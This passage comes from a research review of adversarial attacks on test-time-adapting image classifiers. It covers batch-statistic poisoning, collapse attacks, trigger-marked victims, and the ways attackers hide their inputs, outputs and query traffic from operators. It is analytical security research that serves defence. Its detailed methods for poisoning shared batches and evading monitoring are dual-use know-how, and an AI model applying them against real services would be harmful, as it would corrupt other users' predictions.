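where $n$ is the batch size and the hats mark normalised values. Wu and colleagues derive this in an appendix, where the printed version has a minus sign inside the bracket, but differentiating their formula gives a plus. The 1 is the effect through the mean, and the product is the effect through the variance. Each malicious input has an influence of roughly $1/n$, so what counts is the attacker's share of the batch. The product also gives extra leverage to extreme values, if the target is itself far from the mean.

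These small shifts build up in a deep network. Park and colleagues plotted the internal features of benign and malicious inputs layer by layer and found that they looked alike in the early layers, but the malicious inputs became outliers in deeper layers.

Leaving out the inner step changes the attack's success rate very little under the usual settings. Wu and colleagues ran both versions and found that success rates mostly differed by less than one percentage point, with a largest gap of about 2.5 points. Neither version was consistently better, but the one with the inner step took about ten times as much computing. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, replacing the search procedure with a different published one changed the results by less than 1.5 points.

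The search for malicious pictures ignored the gradient step, an approximation that gets worse when adaptation moves the model further. With 5 malicious pictures in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, the targeted attack on TENT succeeded in 75.7% of trials. Success fell to 52.0% when the experimenters raised the model's learning rate fivefold, and to 58.1% when the model took five gradient steps per batch. With 20 malicious pictures, it stayed above 98% in both cases. The drops don't necessarily mean that faster adaptation is safer, since they may come from the approximation. The higher learning rate also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4 points.

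A single-level attack exploits only the statistics of one batch, so Su and colleagues' objection applies to it, and one can infer little about harm to later users from its success rates.

### How often targeted attacks succeed

Wu and colleagues ran one trial on each batch of 200 pictures. They picked one benign picture and one wrong label at random, replaced some of the other pictures with malicious ones, and checked whether the adapted model gave that picture the chosen label. Across 15 corruptions at severity level 3, they ran 750 trials on each of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and 375 on ImageNet-C. They used a 26-layer network for the CIFAR benchmarks and a 50-layer one for ImageNet-C.

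They tested six adaptation methods: test-time batch normalisation alone, TENT, and hard, soft, robust and conjugate pseudo-labelling. Conjugate pseudo-labelling derives its pseudo-labels from the loss function used in the original training. The five methods that update weights started each trial with the weights left by the previous one, as they would in continuous use.

The table gives the main results for targeted and indiscriminate attacks. The targeted columns show the attack's success rate under test-time batch normalisation and under whichever of the six methods resisted the attack best. The error columns show error on benign inputs under test-time batch normalisation.

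| Benchmark | Malicious inputs in 200 | Targeted success, batch normalisation | Targeted success, lowest of six methods | Benign error, no attack | Benign error, indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 10.7% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 82.9% | 10.7% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.1% | 36.6% | 43.8% |
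| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 71.6% | 38.6% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 99.9% | 34.5% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 57.9% | 48.0% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 92.8% | 48.0% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% | 47.8% | 79.0% |

Malicious pictures making up 5% of a batch were enough to control an answer reliably on only one of the three benchmarks, ImageNet-C, where ten of them succeeded in over 92% of trials against every method. On CIFAR-10-C, ten succeeded in only about a quarter of trials. The success rate came close to 100% with 16 malicious pictures on ImageNet-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 64 on CIFAR-10-C.

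Wu and colleagues don't isolate the reason for this difference. One possibility is that an ImageNet picture, at 224 by 224 pixels, gives the attacker 49 times as many pixels to adjust as a CIFAR picture. Another is that the ImageNet classifier is less confident in its predictions before the attack, which makes them easier to change. Some results fit the second explanation. Attacks succeeded more often at higher corruption severities, where accuracy is lower, and the hardest corruption to attack was brightness, where accuracy is highest. Attacks with five malicious pictures succeeded in 48% of ImageNet-C trials with altered brightness and in all of those with defocus blur, though each corruption accounts for only 25 trials.

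As the single-layer formula predicts, the attacker's share of the batch also matters in the experiments. Wu and colleagues kept the malicious share at 10%, which is one image in a batch of ten, and varied the batch size from 10 to 200. Under test-time batch normalisation, the attack's success rate stayed between 55% and 61% on CIFAR-10-C and at practically 100% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C, however, it fell from about 94% in batches of 200 to 75% in batches of ten.

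The type of network also affected how often the attack succeeded. Wu and colleagues first suspected that networks with more batch normalisation layers would be easier to attack, because each layer gives the attacker another set of statistics to shift. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious pictures, the attack succeeded in 79% of trials against a network with 16 such layers, and in about 93% against two networks with 25 and 28. With only 10 malicious pictures, the network with 16 layers was the easiest to attack, at 42%. Wu and colleagues then revised their hypothesis to say that extra layers help an attacker who has enough malicious inputs. The three networks differ in many other ways, so these results can't settle whether the number of layers explains the difference.

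Test-time batch normalisation alone was usually the most vulnerable method, as expected for an attack that targets batch statistics. Adding a gradient step gave limited protection, lowering the attack's success rate by at most 6.7 percentage points on ImageNet-C with 10 malicious pictures. ETA, a version of the EATA method that learns only from selected inputs, did better when the attacker had few pictures. Five malicious pictures succeeded in 41% of ImageNet-C trials against ETA, compared with 76% against TENT, but 20 succeeded against ETA in over 99%. ETA selects inputs only for the gradient step, so the rejected ones still affect the batch statistics.

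Park and colleagues checked this result by repeating the experiment with other trained models and at the highest corruption severity. Against test-time batch normalisation, attacks using 40 malicious pictures in 200 succeeded in 84% of CIFAR-10-C trials, and attacks using 20 succeeded in 98% of ImageNet-C trials. These rates are a little lower than the originals but support the same conclusion. The rates were much lower for some newer adaptation methods, especially those that blend older statistics with the current batch's.

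Park and colleagues also tested the attack on semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a scene, for instance as road or pedestrian, instead of giving the whole picture one label. They took a segmentation model trained on real street scenes, let it adapt to synthetic ones in batches of three, and made one of the three malicious. The attack gave a chosen pixel in another picture the chosen wrong label in 69% of trials. The malicious share, one picture in three, is closer to the high end of the classification experiments than to the 5% case.

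### How much damage indiscriminate attacks do

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, putting 20 malicious pictures in a batch of 200 raised the error rate on benign ImageNet-C pictures from 47.8% to 79.0% under test-time batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious pictures raised it from 10.7% to 28.0%. With the other adaptation methods they tested, 20 malicious pictures raised the ImageNet-C error rate somewhat less, by between 24 and 30 points.

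At these rates, 5 malicious pictures on ImageNet-C caused about 18 additional errors among the 195 benign ones, or between three and four per malicious picture. Twenty malicious pictures caused about 56 additional errors among 180 benign ones, or just under three per malicious picture. On CIFAR-10-C, each malicious picture caused less than one additional error.

An attacker needs fewer malicious inputs to control one prediction than to make most predictions wrong. On ImageNet-C, under test-time batch normalisation, ten malicious pictures gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 99.5% of trials, but the same number raised the overall error rate by only 19 percentage points. A targeted attack only has to move one picture towards one label, whereas an indiscriminate attack has to cause errors on many pictures at once, and a shift in the normalisation statistics that pushes one picture towards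 an error may leave another unaffected or even correct its prediction.

The damage can also exceed the benefit of adapting. Without an attack, adapting reduced the ImageNet-C error rate by more than 12 points compared with a frozen model. Five malicious pictures raised the error rate by about 9 points, which still left users better off than with a frozen model, but twenty raised it by 31 points, which probably left them worse off.

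An attacker can cause general damage through the update to the model's weights, even when the model doesn't use batch normalisation. Wu and colleagues tested this on test-time training, the older method in which the model learns to predict how far each picture has been rotated. They used a network that normalises each picture separately, and corrupted the rotation task by submitting pictures turned upside down. With 40 such pictures in a batch of 200, the error rate on benign CIFAR-10-C pictures rose from 14.5% to 25.4%. The attack didn't require searching for pixel values or using the model's weights.

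Repeating an attack can increase the damage. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues let the model adapt to a series of benign batches and then attacked a single batch, which they call an instant attack. In a cumulative attack, they put malicious inputs into every batch from the start. For TENT on CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious inputs per batch, the error rate on benign inputs was 28.1% under the instant indiscriminate attack and 35.7% under the cumulative one. The targeted attack's success rate hardly changed, rising from 72.4% to 74.2%, as expected when the attacker chooses a new target for each batch.

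Accumulation cannot explain all of the increase in error, though. The error rate under plain test-time batch normalisation also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, and that method carries nothing from one batch to the next. Some other difference between the two experiments must explain that rise, and may explain much of TENT's as well.

### Why the two goals need different measures

Park and colleagues write out the two standard measures. For a targeted attack over $T$ trials, the attack success rate is the share in which the target receives the chosen label:

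$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x^*_t;\,\tilde\theta_t) = \dot y_t\big]$$

For an indiscriminate attack, the error rate is the share of benign inputs that the model gets wrong, averaged over the trials:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_t} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x;\,\tilde\theta_t) \neq y\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde\theta_t$ is the adapted model.

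Even without an attack, a model makes some of the mistakes that an indiscriminate attacker wants, but it rarely makes the exact mistake that a targeted attacker has chosen. If an ImageNet classifier is wrong 48% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the 999 wrong classes, it gives any particular wrong label about 0.05% of the time. With ten classes and an error rate of 11%, the figure is about 1%. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, but the measured rates are also low. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports how often unattacked models gave the attacker's chosen label to pictures carrying a special visual mark: about 3% to 4% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, under 1% on CIFAR-100-C and about 0.1% or less on ImageNet-C. A targeted success rate of 90% therefore needs almost no correction for mistakes the model would have made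 anyway.

An indiscriminate attack should be measured by how much it raises the error rate, because the model would make many errors without it. Wu and colleagues' attacked model misclassified 79% of benign ImageNet-C images, but it would have misclassified 48% anyway, so the attack added 31 percentage points. Park and colleagues' rerun ended at a similar 81.5%, but it used a higher corruption severity, at which the model already misclassified 66.6% of images. The attack therefore added only 15 points, about half as many.

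The baseline also has to be measured on the same benign images as the attack. Changing the number of malicious inputs changes the set of benign ones, so Wu and colleagues compute a separate baseline for each number. On CIFAR-100-C these baselines range from 34.5% to 38.6%. With 20 malicious inputs the error rate was 52.0%, which is 13.4 points above the matching baseline. Using the lowest baseline instead would give a rise of 17.5 points.

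Researchers sometimes use the same name for different measures. Su and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the classification error on benign inputs, so a classifier that gets half its pictures wrong has a 50% attack success rate before anyone attacks it. Their percentages can't be compared with the targeted attack success rates that Wu and colleagues report.

Definitions of a targeted attack also vary. Nguyen and Nguyen distinguish untargeted attacks from two kinds of targeted attack: class-wise attacks, which push a whole class towards a chosen label, and sample-wise attacks, which affect only the inputs the attacker has marked. They classify the Distribution Invading Attack as global and class-wise, although its targeted loss contains only one image. They reason that adaptation works on batches, so forcing some inputs towards a label pulls similar inputs towards it too. This reasoning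 concerns an attack's side effects, whereas Wu and colleagues define a targeted attack by what the attacker is trying to achieve.

Nguyen and Nguyen also argue that untargeted attacks offer a rational attacker little concrete benefit. This seems right for someone who wants a particular picture accepted or rejected, but a competitor who wants to discredit a service, or an extortionist who wants to be paid to stop, could benefit from making the model fail broadly. Barreno and colleagues' category of availability attacks covers these cases.

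### Collapse: when a model stops predicting some classes

A model can fail in a way that neither measure captures well. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define collapse as the disappearance of one or more classes from a model's answers. Let $Y_t$ be the true class of an input at step $t$ and $\hat Y_t$ the model's prediction. The model has collapsed from step $\tau$ if there is some non-empty set of classes $S$ such that

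$$\Pr\{Y_t \in S\} > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \lim_{t\to\tau}\Pr\{\hat Y_t \in S\} = 0$$

The model still receives pictures from these classes but no longer predicts them. In the extreme case, it gives every picture the same label.

Collapse differs from a general loss of accuracy in how the errors are distributed. For example, two classifiers with ten equally common classes could both be wrong 20% of the time. The first hasn't collapsed if its error rate is 20% in every class. The second has collapsed if it gets every picture of a truck wrong because it never answers "truck", while its error rate across the other nine classes is about 11%.

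Collapse can also outlast the damage from an indiscriminate attack on plain test-time batch normalisation, which ends with the batch. Hoang and colleagues describe collapse as irrecoverable unless the operator restores the original weights, because the model learns from its own predictions. Once it stops predicting a class, it cannot relearn that class from any input. In the repeated game, an attacker who wants lasting collapse must influence the weights that the service keeps, whereas the single-level Distribution Invading Attack only needs to influence the current predictions.

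Adaptation can make a model less accurate than a frozen one even without an attacker. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, an adaptation method, through the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 20 times in succession to imitate conditions that recur, such as day and night for a surveillance camera. RoTTA's error rate was lower than the frozen model's at first, but later rose above it.

They explain the process with a simplified model of two classes, 0 and 1, whose members are points on a line scattered around the centres $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The classifier labels each point according to which class it fits better, and then moves its estimate of that class's centre towards the points it has just labelled. Suppose that a share $\epsilon_t$ of the points it labels 0 really belong to class 1. These points pull its estimate of the centre of class 0 towards $\mu_1$. If $d_t$ is the expected distance that remains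 between that estimate and $\mu_1$, then

$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\, p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the update rate and $p_0$ is the share of points that truly belong to class 0. The estimate is certain to keep moving the wrong way whenever

$$\epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{d_{t-1}}{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}$$

At the start the right-hand side is zero, so any errors of this kind cause some drift. Once the estimate has moved a tenth of the way, the share of errors must exceed 10% to guarantee further drift, and once it has moved a fifth of the way, the share must exceed 20%. If the errors stay at a constant low level, the estimate may therefore settle. If they grow along with the drift, which can happen because a displaced centre produces more errors, the model collapses and eventually assigns all the data to class 0.

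An attacker can deliberately make the model's errors grow. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) was the first paper to make collapse an attack objective. The attacker picks a victim class, submits labelled pictures of it, keeps those that the model gets wrong, and sends them again without needing to alter them. The model trains on its wrong answers as if they were correct, so it becomes steadily more confident in them.

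They attacked seven adaptation methods for 500 rounds, with batches of 64 pictures and ten victim classes for each benchmark. They measured the error rate in each class, averaged it over all classes, and compared the result with that of the same model without an attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error rose from 28.4% to 37.2% for ROID and from 31.1% to 34.2% for CoTTA. The largest proportional rise, from 33.9% to 47.0%, was for PeTTA, which the same researchers had designed to prevent collapse. On ImageNet-C the rises were smaller, at most about 7 points.

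This measure doesn't test directly for collapse as they define it. If a model with ten classes stops predicting one of them, the average rises by at most 10 points, so PeTTA's 13-point rise must include damage to other classes. With 1,000 classes, losing one class completely adds at most 0.1 points, so EATA's rise of only 0.03 points on ImageNet-C could mean either that it resisted the attack or that it lost the victim class entirely. Counts of the labels that a simple baseline method gave to each CIFAR-10-C class are better evidence. As the attack went on, the model increasingly labelled pictures of the victim class as the class it had most often confused them with.

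## What makes an attack stealthy?

A targeted attack can leave several traces. Other users may get wrong answers, the malicious inputs may look odd, the model may start giving one label unusually often, and the attacker's queries appear in the service's logs. Researchers call an attack "stealthy" when it hides any one of these traces, so a stealthy attack may still be easy to notice from the others.

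| What stays close to normal | Who might otherwise notice | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' answers | Those users, or an operator who audits accuracy | The correct answers for some inputs |
| The malicious inputs | A person or program that inspects inputs | A sense of what ordinary inputs look like |
| Statistics of the model's outputs | An operator without correct answers | Records of outputs from normal operation |
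| The number and timing of queries | An operator who monitors accounts | Logs of who sent what, and when |

### Protecting other users' answers

A targeted attack can change other pictures' labels too, especially on CIFAR-10-C, where the attacker needs more malicious inputs than on ImageNet-C. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss for the targeted attack:

$$L_{\text{stealthy}} = -\log p(\dot y \mid x^*) \;-\; \frac{\omega}{|B|-1}\sum_{\substack{(x,y)\in B\\ x\neq x^*}} \log p(y\mid x)$$

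The first term is the ordinary targeted loss. The second falls as the model becomes more confident in the correct labels of the other benign inputs. The weight $\omega$ sets how much the attacker cares about those inputs, and $\omega = 0$ gives the ordinary targeted attack.

Wu and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious inputs per batch, test-time batch normalisation and three networks. At $\omega = 0.1$, accuracy on the other benign inputs was only about 2 percentage points lower than without an attack, and the attack still succeeded in more than 75% of trials. The second term typically lowered the attack's success rate by about 10 percentage points, but by much more on the wide 28-layer network.

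A 2-point drop in accuracy is hard to detect. In a batch of 200 with 40 malicious inputs and one target, the model would normally get about 17 of the other 159 pictures wrong, and the attack adds about three errors. Chance alone makes the error rate vary by about 2.5 points between batches of that size, so even an operator who had the correct answers for the whole batch would probably not notice. Seeing the drop clearly would take roughly 1,000 labelled pictures from attacked batches, which is more than an attack on a single batch affects.

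This kind of stealth does not hide the attack from the victim, who may know that the label is wrong. It also requires the attacker to know the correct labels of other users' pictures, as the indiscriminate attack does. If the weight is large enough, the attacker would even benefit from correcting mistakes the model would otherwise have made.

### Making malicious inputs look ordinary

Wu and colleagues tested two disguises, one of which limits how much each pixel can change. On ImageNet-C, with five malicious pictures per batch, the attack was about as successful with a limit of 32 steps on the 0 to 255 scale as with no limit. With a limit of 8 steps, the altered pictures look almost identical to the originals, but the attacker needed about 32 malicious pictures in a batch of 200 for a success rate near 100%, compared with about 16 without a limit. These counts are approximate because the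 experiment doubled the number of malicious pictures each time, but they suggest that the 8-step limit roughly doubles how many the attacker must submit.

The other disguise imitates bad weather. For snow, the attacker covers small parts of a clean picture with simulated flakes and adjusts their strength and direction to make the attack work. For fog, the attacker adjusts the random pattern that a standard graphics algorithm uses to draw it. Wu and colleagues put 20 such pictures into batches where the benign pictures had the same kind of corruption. Across six adaptation methods, the attack succeeded in 60% to 68% of trials with snow and 72% to 84% with fog. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the difference between snow and fog could be partly chance. Both ranges are well below the 100% success rate of 20 unrestricted malicious pictures.

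Simulated snow hides an attack well only when other users are also sending snowy pictures, so the attacker has to know something about current conditions. But operators use test-time adaptation because they expect corrupted pictures, so corruption is a poor reason to reject one. Nguyen and Nguyen also argue that such a service receives too many inputs for people to inspect reliably.

Hoang and colleagues point out that a trained detector can recognise small adversarial changes that people cannot see. Their attack avoids this problem by resubmitting unaltered pictures that the model has misclassified. But the attacker keeps sending pictures of one class, many of them repeats, so a check for duplicates might catch the attack even though each picture looks normal.

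A picture that looks strange to a person can also seem ordinary to the network. Su and colleagues limit pixel changes partly to make them harder for people to notice, but their limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 steps out of 255, allows changes that are usually easy to see. They also keep each malicious picture's internal features close to those of the original so that the damage carries over to other users' pictures. This similarity could also help the attacker evade a detector that examines those features. In Park and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the Distribution Invading Attack's malicious inputs stood out clearly in the network's deeper layers.

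### Victims marked by a trigger

An operator who doesn't know the correct answers cannot measure a model's accuracy, but can still track how often the model gives each label and how confident it is. In their 2026 attack, Nguyen and Nguyen try to keep these figures close to what they would be without an attack, a property they call distributional stealth. They argue that most targeted attacks lack this property because their side effects on similar pictures make the target label suspiciously common.

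In this threat model, the attacker knows the model's architecture and originally released weights, but not the adapted weights, the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs. Since the attacker cannot see a particular picture to target, the victims are all pictures with a trigger, a visual mark the attacker has chosen. The attacker wants these pictures to get the target label, whatever their true class, and predictions for all other pictures to stay close to normal.

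The two main triggers in the experiments are a set of patches in the four corners of the picture and a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. In practice, the attacker might put a sticker on an object that someone else will photograph, or hide a mark in content that a victim's application will process. The attacker therefore never has to see the picture that reaches the service.

This attack uses a trigger, so the attacker has to change something that ends up in the victim's picture. Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack leaves that picture unaltered. A user who controls both the scene and the image file could keep the trigger out, but would still be exposed to the Distribution Invading Attack. The idea of a trigger comes from backdoor attacks, except that here the attacker never touches the original training data.

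To prepare the malicious inputs, the attacker simulates shared batches on the released model, using only their own pictures:

1. Divide the pictures at random into stand-in victims, support pictures and bystanders.
2. Add the trigger to the stand-in victims and a small adjustable change to each support picture. Leave the bystanders unaltered.
3. Run all three groups through the model as one batch, and measure both how strongly the triggered pictures move towards the target label and how much the bystanders' predictions change.
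4. Adjust the changes to the support pictures, keeping every pixel within 16 steps of its original value.

The attacker repeats this 500 times. Each time, stand-in victims make up 5% to 20% of the batch and support pictures make up 40% to 60%. Because the groups vary, the attacker finds alterations that work with many combinations of pictures, including, they hope, those other users will send. The attacker then submits the altered pictures to the real service. As in the Distribution Invading Attack, these pictures influence other predictions through the batch statistics.

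### Two goals that conflict

The attacker tries to reduce two losses. Let $V$ be the stand-in victims, $R$ the bystanders and $T(x)$ the picture $x$ with the trigger added. Let $\hat p$ be the model's probabilities when the batch contains the triggers and altered pictures, and $p$ its probabilities for the same batch without them. The losses are then

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\log \hat p(\dot y\mid T(x))$$

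$$L_{\text{stealth}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\sum_{c} p(c\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{\hat p(c\mid x)}$$

The stealth loss is zero when the attack leaves every bystander's prediction unchanged. Unlike Wu and colleagues' second term, it doesn't require correct labels, and minimizing it preserves the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. This suits an attacker hiding from an operator who has no labels and so can notice that predictions have changed but can't tell which ones are wrong.

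Nguyen and Nguyen found that the gradients of the two losses conflicted in 99.9% of steps, meaning that the angle between them was more than 90 degrees. This is plausible because any shift in the batch statistics that moves the triggered pictures tends to move the bystanders too.

Simply adding the stealth loss to the trigger loss gives a stealthy attack that usually fails. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, the average success rate over five adaptation methods fell from 87.4% with the trigger loss alone to 37.7% with both losses. PCGrad and CAGrad, two standard techniques for reconciling conflicting gradients, did little better because they treat both goals as equally important. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that an attacker shouldn't weigh the goals equally, since a well-hidden attack is worthless if it fails.

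They therefore start from the gradient of the trigger loss, $a$, and allow the gradient of the stealth loss, $c$, to change it only within limits. The attacker chooses the update direction $d$ by solving

$$\max_{d}\;\min_{0\le w\le 1}\;\big(wa + (1-w)c\big)^{\top} d \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-a\|_M \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|$$

The expression on the left is the predicted improvement for whichever weighting of the two goals benefits least. The constraint keeps $d$ close to $a$. It measures distance as $\|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^{\top}Mv}$, with

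$$M = I + \lambda uu^{\top}, \qquad \lambda = \kappa(1-\cos\theta)$$

Here $u$ is the direction from the normalised $a$ towards the normalised $c$, $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The more the two goals conflict, the less $d$ can move in the direction $u$.

The constraint guarantees that $a^{\top}d \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|^2$, so a small enough step always reduces the trigger loss. Keeping pixels within their limits can break this guarantee, but in a test on CIFAR-10-C only about 3% of updates failed to reduce the loss, and discarding them hardly changed the success rate. The constraint doesn't guarantee a lower stealth loss, and if the gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions, every permitted step increases the stealth loss.

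The table shows each approach's results on CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger. Both stealth metrics compare the model's predictions on non-targeted inputs with and without the attack, and lower values mean a smaller change. Entropy drift is the distance between the two distributions of prediction entropy. Augmentation inconsistency is the change in how often the model gives different labels to a picture and an altered copy of it.

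| Approach | Success rate | Entropy drift | Augmentation inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger loss only | 87.4% | 0.245 | 20.12 |
| Sum of both losses | 37.7% | 0.078 | 5.81 |
| PCGrad | 38.6% | 0.153 | 10.17 |
| CAGrad | 48.7% | 0.165 | 10.96 |
| Same method, with ordinary distance | 79.9% | 0.218 | 16.64 |
| Full method | 91.0% | 0.225 | 20.19 |

On these two metrics, the full method is barely stealthier than the attack that ignores stealth. Its entropy drift is about 8% lower, but its augmentation inconsistency is slightly higher. The approaches that did much better on stealth all lost at least 38 percentage points of success. The version with ordinary distance falls in between, with lower inconsistency but 11 points less success than the full method. The sum gives both losses equal weight, so a smaller weight on stealth, like Wu and colleagues' $\omega = 0.1$, might also have been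 a useful compromise.

Nguyen and Nguyen's full method is stealthier than the trigger loss alone, mainly because it has less effect on how often the model gives each label. They report that the trigger loss alone produced clear spikes in some labels, while the full method produced a much smaller shift.

The special distance also seems to matter less on ImageNet-C, judging by their settings. They set $\kappa$ to 10 on the CIFAR benchmarks, which can cut the permitted movement along $u$ to less than a quarter. On ImageNet-C they set it to 0.01, which cuts the movement by at most 1%, so the method's high success rate there must come from its other parts.

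### How normal the outputs look

Nguyen and Nguyen compared their attack with two earlier ones, one by Su and colleagues and one from *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* that needs no labelled test inputs. Neither was designed for triggers, so in their original form both gave triggered pictures the target label in only 5% to 9% of cases on CIFAR-10-C and under 1% on the other benchmarks. For a fairer comparison, Nguyen and Nguyen used the earlier attacks' losses with their own simulated batches. The success rates below are averages over five adaptation methods and both triggers.

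| Benchmark | Loss | Success rate | Entropy drift | Augmentation inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Su and colleagues | 34.9% | 0.16 | 18.08 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Label-free attack | 55.4% | 0.60 | 28.06 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Nguyen and Nguyen | 88.2% | 0.23 | 21.14 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Su and colleagues | 54.3% | 0.10 | 14.39 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Label-free attack | 62.7% | 0.62 | 19.09 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Nguyen and Nguyen | 82.6% | 0.16 | 15.36 |
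| ImageNet-C | Su and colleagues | 37.5% | 0.15 | 17.95 |
| ImageNet-C | Label-free attack | 85.4% | 0.60 | 31.07 |
| ImageNet-C | Nguyen and Nguyen | 93.6% | 0.24 | 22.29 |

The new attack succeeded most often on every benchmark. It was stealthier than the label-free attack but less stealthy than the one that used Su and colleagues' loss, which succeeded much less often. On CIFAR-10-C, the new attack also moved the distribution of labels less far from its unattacked state than the label-free attack did. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.006 for the new attack and more than 0.03 for the label-free one.

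These comparisons show which attack disturbs the outputs least, but not whether an operator would miss it. That depends on how much the same figures vary between ordinary batches, which the comparisons don't include. If augmentation inconsistency is in percentage points, as its size suggests, a value of 21 is a large change.

The measurements of entropy drift and augmentation inconsistency also exclude the triggered pictures, which an operator cannot do. If 5% of a service's pictures carried the trigger and all of them got the target label, that label's share would rise from 10% to 14.5% with ten equally common classes. With 1,000 classes, it would rise from 0.1% to about 5%, which would be easy to notice. Distributional stealth therefore depends on triggered pictures being rare, especially when there are many classes.

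The attacker's own pictures can also reveal the attack. In the main experiments they make up half of each batch, and the model is even more confident about them than about benign pictures. An operator who tracked confidence across the whole batch might see a change that the metrics don't capture. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that they did not test every kind of monitoring, and mention detectors that track changes over time or look for unusual internal features.

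The attack works less well when the attacker supplies fewer pictures. When the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50% of the batch, the average success rate was about 60%. When the share was usually close to 10%, the rate was about 38%, still higher than the two earlier attacks, which stayed below 10%. Success also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, it ranged from 90% to 96% across adaptation methods for a 32-layer network, but from 41% to 76% for a 50-layer one. The trigger doesn't have to be visible, since success ranged from 81% to nearly 100% with one that warps the picture almost imperceptibly.

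### Were earlier targeted attacks aimed at whole classes?

Nguyen and Nguyen call earlier targeted attacks class-wise, and Hoang and colleagues similarly describe the goal of a targeted attack as making the model predict a target class for inputs from a victim class. The Distribution Invading Attack instead aims to mislabel one chosen image.

The attack might still have affected the target's whole class, but the stealthy version's results make this unlikely. On CIFAR-10-C, about 16 of the other 159 benign pictures would be in the target's class. Misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points, but at $\omega = 0.1$ it fell by about 2. That drop is about three extra errors, which could all be in the target's class, so the attack may have changed the predictions for some similar pictures. Without the stealth term, the side effects were larger.

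"Class-wise" better describes Hoang and colleagues' attack, which tries to stop a model from predicting a victim class. The term also partly fits one of Su and colleagues' attacks, in which the attacker assigns each class a wrong class and pushes malicious pictures towards it, although that attack aims to cause general damage.

Nguyen and Nguyen add a trigger, a mark that lets the attacker select victims without seeing them. The attacker can affect many unseen pictures this way, but only those that carry the mark. Wu and colleagues' attacker can choose any unaltered picture but, in the main version of the attack, has to read it first.

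### Sending few queries, or spreading them out

An operator may notice an attacker's traffic even if every input and output looks normal. In the attack Su and colleagues describe, the attacker hides the search for malicious inputs by running it on a surrogate model. In one test, they varied the search from 10 to 60 steps per input. Adding steps made the attack more effective up to about 40 steps but helped little after that, and the extra steps added no queries to the real service.

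An attacker can send the finished inputs to the service in a burst or spread them out. Su and colleagues compared the two, keeping the total number the same. A burst generally did more damage, probably because consecutive malicious batches distort the model's updates more effectively, but the difference was small. With the more damaging of their two attacks, the average error rate on CIFAR-10-C rose by 18.9 percentage points when the malicious batches came in a burst and by 18.0 when they were evenly spaced. On ImageNet-C, it rose by 9.5 and 7.7 points. An attacker can therefore avoid a suspicious burst of traffic and still do most of the damage.

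Knowing when the victim's input will arrive saves far more queries, because the attacker then needs malicious inputs in only one batch. Wu and colleagues also consider an attacker who doesn't know which batch will contain the victim's input. For malicious inputs to make up 5% of that batch on average, this attacker has to supply 5% of all the inputs the service receives.

Attacks that are well hidden in other ways can require a lot of traffic. Hoang and colleagues list the long period of continuous submissions as a limitation of their attack, which used as many as 32,000 submissions in their experiments. Nguyen and Nguyen let the attacker supply half of all inputs in their main experiments, as do Su and colleagues. Splitting these inputs among many accounts would make each account look less suspicious, but the attacker would still have to send as many inputs as all the other users combined.

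## How much must the attacker know about the model?

When a model is frozen, a "white-box" attacker has its weights. An adapting model's weights change with every update, so "white-box" could mean that the attacker has the weights the developer released, $\theta_0$, or the weights the service holds just before it processes a particular batch, $\theta_t$. The attacker may or may not also know the service's adaptation method, its settings (such as the learning rate), and any defence the operator has added.

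How much an attacker can learn about the current model $\theta_t$ from the released model $\theta_0$ depends on the adaptation method. Plain test-time batch normalisation never changes the stored weights, so anyone who has the released model also has the current one. The same is true if the operator resets the model after every batch. TENT changes under 1% of the parameters, but the changes accumulate. TTT changes the whole feature extractor, so an attacker who has only the released model is missing a good deal.

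Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker would have the original model, $\theta_0$. Su and colleagues expect so, because services can build on well-known open-source models. Hoang and colleagues object that most commercial services reveal neither the original model nor its training data.

### What each study assumes

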